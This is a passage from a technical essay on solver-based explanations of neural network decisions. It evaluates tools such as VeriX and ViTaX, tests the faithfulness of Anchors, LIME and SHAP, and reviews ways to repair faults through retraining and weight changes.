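An incomplete list of explanations can mislead too. Suppose a classifier answers yes if X and Z are true, or if Y is true and Z is false. When all three are true, the explanations are {X, Z} and {X, Y}. Darwiche and Hirth point out that an earlier enumeration method could miss the second. If Z is a protected feature, the decision would then look biased, because the only explanation listed includes Z, even though changing Z alone wouldn't change the decision. They avoid this by computing the "complete reason", which is all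 the decision's explanations joined by "or". For a classifier already compiled into a suitable circuit, this takes time proportional to the circuit's size, even if there are exponentially many explanations. *Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI* (2020) describes a decision with five explanations, three of which mention a protected feature, the applicant's rich hometown. The decision is unbiased because two explanations don't mention the hometown, but the classifier is biased because the other three do.

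Like any query about the network alone, the test misses indirect effects, such as that of sex through occupation.

### Does it use the right part of the input?

Wu and colleagues applied VeriX to a network that helps an aircraft taxi. A camera on the right wing photographs the taxiway, and software crops out the sky and the aircraft's nose and shrinks the picture to 27 × 54 greyscale pixels. The network estimates how far the aircraft is from the centreline, so a controller can correct its position. Since the output is a number, the explanation guarantees that the estimate stays within a chosen distance of the original if the pixels in the explanation stay fixed and the others each change by at most 5%.

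In the six examples Wu and colleagues show, the estimates were within about 0.2 metres of the true position. The explanations mostly covered the centreline and the outline of the more distant line. In some pictures, they also included an area at the bottom middle with no line. Wu and colleagues reason that the network's estimate must depend on the centreline being absent there, much as a digit classifier's output must depend on ink being absent in certain places.

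This is reassuring, but they found no fault and so had nothing to repair. They also judged the pictures by eye, without comparing them with those of a network known to be faulty. They go too far in suggesting that modest changes in brightness will not compromise taxiing, because the guarantee holds only while the pixels in the explanation keep their exact values, and a change in the weather alters those pixels too.

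A more general problem with judging a network by where its explanation lies is that the location can depend on the order in which the tool tests the pixels. Wu and colleagues compared VeriX and VeriX+ on a picture of a 30 mph sign, using the same network. The VeriX explanation had 276 pixels, many of them scattered over the background. The VeriX+ explanation had 117, concentrated on the number, and the researchers write that it makes more sense. But both explanations are correct, and they differ because the tools tested the pixels in different orders. Depending on which explanation they saw, a developer might have started looking for a fault in the network or approved it.

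A direct query doesn't depend on the order. The developer can mark the region that ought to matter, fix it, let everything else vary and check whether the class can change. This is the test for a biased decision, with the background as the protected feature. If the class can't change, the network doesn't need the background to classify this image, within the chosen limit. If it can, the solver returns an altered image that the network classifies differently.

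### Which predictions are suspect?

Wu and colleagues noticed that VeriX+ explanations are larger when the network is wrong. For one digit classifier, explanations averaged 177 pixels for correct predictions and 399 for incorrect ones, excluding images with empty explanations. For images altered by an attacker, the averages were 466 and 562.

The running example shows why this might happen. If each feature can change by at most 0.3, the input (1, 0, 0) has explanations that fix only one feature. The input (1, 0.2, 0.2) is in the same class but closer to the boundary, with a score of −0.1. Raising either x2 or x3 to 0.5 is enough to change its class, so an explanation must fix both. Networks tend to make mistakes near the boundary, where explanations also need to fix more features.

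Wu and colleagues tested whether the size of an explanation can help identify incorrect predictions. They collected 500 correct and 500 incorrect predictions for handwritten digits, and the same numbers for traffic signs. They used 700 of each thousand to train a simple classifier that compares a new prediction with the most similar known ones, based on explanation size and the network's confidence. On the remaining 300, its accuracy at separating correct from incorrect predictions was 82% for digits and 73% for traffic signs, compared with about 50% for guessing.

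Explanation size alone was competitive with the baseline, the network's confidence (its highest class probability), which is an established way to flag errors. Wu and colleagues don't report a classifier trained on confidence alone, so it isn't clear how much size adds to the 82% and 73%. The balanced sample also makes the method look more useful than it would be where errors are rare. If 6% of a network's predictions were wrong and the detector were right 82% of the time on both correct and incorrect predictions, more than three quarters of its warnings would be false alarms. Confidence also requires no extra computation, whereas a VeriX+ explanation took between half a minute and four minutes on these datasets.

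The results were better for detecting inputs of a kind the network wasn't trained on. The researchers gave a digit classifier 300 digits, 300 small photographs and 300 traffic signs, with the photographs and signs cropped and converted to greyscale. They measured detection by AUROC, here the probability that a random non-digit image has a larger explanation than a random digit. The AUROC was 93% for the photographs and 98% for the signs, both higher than when they used the classifier's confidence instead. However, handwritten letters would have been a harder test, because grey photographs look very different from white digits on black and a check of average brightness might catch most of them.

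### Which dangerous confusion is closest?

Ordinary explanations treat all other classes alike, but mistaking a stop sign for a 60 km/h sign is much worse than mistaking it for a no-passing sign. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2026) lets the user name the dangerous class. In its example, the no-passing sign is the nearest alternative to the stop sign, so a test against all classes mostly checks for confusion with the no-passing sign.

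Their tool, ViTaX, works in three steps:

1. Rank the pixels by how strongly each affects the score of the dangerous class, starting with the strongest.
2. Let the first half of the ranking vary within the limit, and check whether the dangerous class can reach the score of the correct one.
3. If it can, try fewer pixels; if it can't, try more. Repeat until the longest safe stretch from the top of the ranking is known.

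The result is a semifactual statement, such as "even if these 31 pixels change by up to this much, the network will not score 60 km/h above stop". In the running network, with class 1 as the dangerous class and a limit of 0.3, x3 comes first. Varying x3 alone cannot change the class, but varying x3 and x2 together can, so the answer is {x3}.

This set is the reverse of an abductive explanation, because its features may vary while all the others stay fixed. The guarantee also covers only the named class, so the network could still switch from "stop" to "no passing".

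For a "straight ahead" arrow sign, with "turn right" as the alternative, ViTaX highlighted the side of the shaft where the right-turn arrowhead would be. This is easier to interpret than a scattered set of background pixels. ViTaX took 12 seconds per digit and 47 per traffic sign, while VeriX took 700 and 1,536. ViTaX needs about 10 queries instead of one per pixel, and has to rule out only one rival class.

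The pixels in a ViTaX set may vary, so a larger set is a stronger guarantee. Wang and colleagues say that a very small or empty set means the network is fragile, yet they count a smaller set as a better explanation. They report 31 pixels for signs against 765 for VeriX, but these numbers measure different things. When they replaced an exact solver with an approximate one, the average set shrank from 130 to 111 pixels because the approximate solver could prove less.

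ViTaX also leaves the user to guess which confusion is both dangerous and close. A developer could instead let all the pixels vary and use binary search to find, for each rival class, the smallest limit at which the network can output that class. This would rank the confusions by distance, and the developer could then look at the dangerous ones among the closest.

### Are other explainers misleading the developer?

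Most developers use Anchors, LIME or SHAP, so a solver may be most useful for checking their results. The test in which Wu and colleagues replaced the background around each anchor looks damning at first. These are the shares of anchors that kept the class in every replacement:

| Replacements per anchor | Digits | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 85% | 72% |
| 100 | 52% | 23% |
| 500 | 40% | 16% |
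| 1,000 | 37% | 15% |

But Anchors only requires an anchor to hold with high probability, by default 95%. An anchor that exactly met this standard would hold for all of 10 random replacements about 60% of the time, and for all of 100 less than 1% of the time. The anchors in the test did better than that, but the test still shows that a developer who treats an anchor as a guarantee will usually be wrong. VeriX doesn't offer a guarantee against new backgrounds either.

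*On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (2019) applies the strict standard to boosted trees, a kind of tree ensemble. It calls an explanation optimistic if the chosen features don't guarantee the prediction over the whole feature space. The table gives the share of optimistic explanations.

| Dataset | LIME | Anchors |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 61.3% | 80.5% |
| Lending | 24.0% | 3.0% |
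| Recidivism | 94.1% | 99.4% |
| Compas | 71.9% | 84.4% |
| German | 85.3% | 99.7% |

A single exception makes an explanation optimistic, so a fairer check of Anchors counts the exceptions. In *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting* (2019), Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues did this for binarized neural networks, whose weights are all 1 or −1. They wrote the network, the anchor and the set of valid inputs as one logical formula. They then used a model counter, which estimates how many assignments satisfy a formula, to count the inputs that match the anchor and how many of those get the predicted class. The second number divided by the first is the anchor's true precision.

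In the Boolean version of the running classifier, four inputs match "x3 = 0" and three of them are in class 0, so this anchor has a precision of 75%.

Narodytska and colleagues trained networks on the Adult, Lending and Recidivism data, with about 25 units per layer. Even at this size, the formulas had between 80,000 and 290,000 clauses. They found the precision Anchors reports was fairly accurate on some datasets and rather inaccurate on others. Part of the discrepancy may arise because the model counter gives every valid combination of features the same weight, including those that hardly ever occur. *Provably Precise, Succinct and Efficient Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) allowed for this by also testing Anchors on uniformly sampled data. The anchors were still imprecise, and often included features that the tree never tested on the way to its decision.

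SHAP is more controversial, because Huang and Marques-Silva object to the scores themselves and not only to errors in estimating them. Their objection is that a feature can have a nonzero score without being in any abductive explanation, or a score of zero although it settles the decision. The Boolean running classifier is an example of the first kind. For the instance (1, 0, 0), with all eight inputs equally likely, the exact scores are:

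| Feature | In an abductive explanation? | SHAP score |
|---|---|---|
| x1 = 1 | no | +0.08 |
| x2 = 0 | yes | −0.29 |
| x3 = 0 | yes | −0.42 |

The average output over all inputs is 0.625 and the output here is 0, so the scores add up to −0.625. x1 has a positive score because setting it to 1 raises the average output, from 0.625 to 0.75 when no other input is fixed.

Marques-Silva points out that users commonly take a score of 0 to mean that a feature contributed nothing. Defenders of SHAP can reply that the score divides among the features the difference between this output and the average output, and was never meant to detect membership in a sufficient set. In the score's favour, x1 = 1 did push towards class 1, as SHAP indicates. Both sides can accept the numbers and still disagree about what a reader will conclude from them. The critics have the better case when the question is which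 features settled this decision. In the earlier tree example, the one feature that guaranteed the output had a score of 0, which is hard to explain to anyone who asked that question.

Marques-Silva also describes efforts to unify the two approaches. One way is to keep Shapley's formula but give a set of features the value 1 if it guarantees the class and 0 otherwise. In the example, x2 and x3 then score 1/2 each and x1 scores 0, so the scores no longer show that x1 pushed the other way.

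### Retraining on counterexamples

Once a solver has found an input that the network gets wrong, the obvious repair is to train on it. The loop goes like this:

1. State a property, such as "no change of up to 0.3 per feature may change the class of (1, 0, 0)".
2. Use the solver to look for a violation. In the running network, it returns (1, 0.3, 0.3).
3. Give this input the correct label and add it to the training data.
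4. Retrain the network and repeat the query, until the solver proves that no violation is left.

The loop may never end, because retraining can remove one violation and create another. If it does end, the proof covers only the stated property. Someone also has to label the counterexamples, which is easy when they are close to a known input but may be impossible when they look like random noise.

Researchers usually generate the training examples with a gradient-based attack, which is much faster than a solver. Wu and colleagues did this for a digit classifier. After every pass through the training data, they altered half of the images with an attack and mixed them with the rest. Accuracy on altered test images rose from 23.7% to 82.7%, while accuracy on ordinary ones fell from 93.8% to 92.9%, which is worthwhile if attacks are likely. But they created the altered test images by attacking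 a different network, and an attack on the retrained network itself would probably have succeeded more often.

The experiment also doesn't show whether examples from a solver would train a network better than examples from an attack. The solver's clearest advantage is that, at the end of the loop, it can prove that no violations remain, whereas an attack can only fail to find one.

### Changing the weights directly

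Retraining changes every weight in a network, even when the fault is small. *NNrepair* (2021) argues that retraining takes a lot of resources, may not work, and can produce a network quite different from the original. It instead adapts methods from the automatic repair of ordinary programs. It first identifies the weights that probably cause the fault, then uses a constraint solver to find small changes to them that correct the output. It restricts these changes to a single layer.

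This restriction keeps the constraints linear, because the faulty input is known and the values that enter the layer are therefore constants.

Take the violation (1, 0.3, 0.3) again. The ReLU returns 0.3 and x3 is 0.3. The last layer multiplies each by 1 and subtracts 0.5, which gives a score of 0.1. Let p, q and r be the changes to the two weights and the constant. The input moves to class 0 if

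0.3(1 + p) + 0.3(1 + q) − 0.5 + r ≤ 0, or 0.3p + 0.3q + r ≤ −0.1.

If we minimise the largest change, the solver lowers all three numbers by 0.0625. The weights become 0.9375, the constant becomes −0.5625, and the score is exactly 0. In this network, the input (1, 0.3, 0.3) has the highest score within the limit, so the repair also makes the whole region safe.

As a side effect, x3 now has to exceed 0.6 instead of 0.5 to produce class 1 without help from the ReLU, so the input (0, 0, 0.55) has moved from class 1 to class 0. If that is wrong, we can add a second constraint that keeps this input in class 1. The smallest repair then needs changes of about 0.097, and raises the weight of x3 instead of lowering it. But (0, 0, 0.52) still changes class, because no constraint covers it. A developer can protect as many known inputs as the solver can handle, but has to measure the effect on other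 inputs with test data.

NNrepair returns a set of "expert" networks, each more accurate on a particular class, so something still has to combine their answers.

Provable repair, which Matthew Sotoudeh and Aditya Thakur introduced in 2021, extends the guarantee from single inputs to whole regions. A ReLU network divides a region into pieces, and on each piece its output is a linear function of the input. If the corners of a piece satisfy a linear requirement, so does every point in the piece. The method therefore lists the corners and solves one linear problem to find a change to a chosen layer that meets the requirement at all of them. If that problem has no solution, no change to that layer can meet the requirement, and the developer can try another.

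Changing the weights of a layer before the last would move the borders between the pieces. Sotoudeh and Thakur avoid this by using the original weights to determine which ReLUs are on and the repaired weights to compute the values. The borders stay in place, but the repaired model is no longer an ordinary ReLU network. The number of pieces also grows quickly with the number of features that vary, so the approach suits regions such as a line between two images better than a region in which every pixel can vary.

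Both kinds of repair need a precise list of wrong answers and their corrections. An explanation can help a developer notice a fault, but a finding such as "the network relies on the background" isn't yet a constraint on the weights.

### Do the explanations help people find faults?

No controlled study seems to have tested whether developers find more faults, or find them faster, with solver-based explanations than with simpler methods. The experiments measure explanation size, computation time and the strength of the guarantee. Wu and colleagues list usefulness to humans and applications to fairness as future work.

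The clearest case is the tree ensemble that used pixels at the edge of the image to distinguish real digits from generated ones. The contrastive explanations helped confirm that fault, but the SHAP scores alone would have shown a developer where to look.

Researchers who study shortcuts evaluate explanations more convincingly by planting a misleading cue in the training data, so that they know what the fault is, and measuring whether a method removes it. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compared five ways of correcting image classifiers that rely on such cues, using scarce data and a strong false correlation, as might occur in medicine. Methods based on explanations generally did better than the others. The most consistent was counterfactual knowledge distillation, which adds counterfactual images to the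 training data to break the false correlation. This method resembles the solver loop above but does not include a proof.

Finding the fault was often harder than repairing it. The other four methods need labels that show which training images contain the misleading cue. People rarely have time to write these labels, and an automatic tool that groups images by their attribution maps had difficulty with complex cues and very small groups. Delzer and Bender also found that the validation data contained too few exceptions to the false correlation to reliably identify the best corrected model. A solver can search for exceptions that aren't in the data. This might help, but only if someone can describe the cue as a set of features, which is easy for a coloured square in a corner but hard for a style of lighting.

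Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, give a reason not to trust an explanation just because it looks right. They placed pictures of clothes on photographic backgrounds and added one of three cues that correlated with the type of clothing: a coloured square, the kind of background or a tint over the whole image. They then compared two ways of using an outline of the garment during training. One changes the images, for example by removing everything outside the outline. The other penalises the network when its attribution map highlights anything outside the outline.

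Penalising the maps raised the share of attribution inside the garment by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy without the misleading cue by at most 1.6 points. Changing the images improved accuracy by up to 4.8 points and made the networks rely more on the garment. This worked best for the square and the backgrounds, and less well for the tint, which an outline can't remove. Several of these gains came with lower accuracy on images that still had the cue, as expected when a network stops relying on it.

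A solver-based guarantee should be harder to improve superficially. If holding the garment's pixels constant provably keeps the class the same, no change to the background within the perturbation region can alter the decision, however the network was trained. Small networks trained with planted cues would be suitable for testing this, and for comparing developers who have such proofs with developers who have only a heat map or a few edited images.
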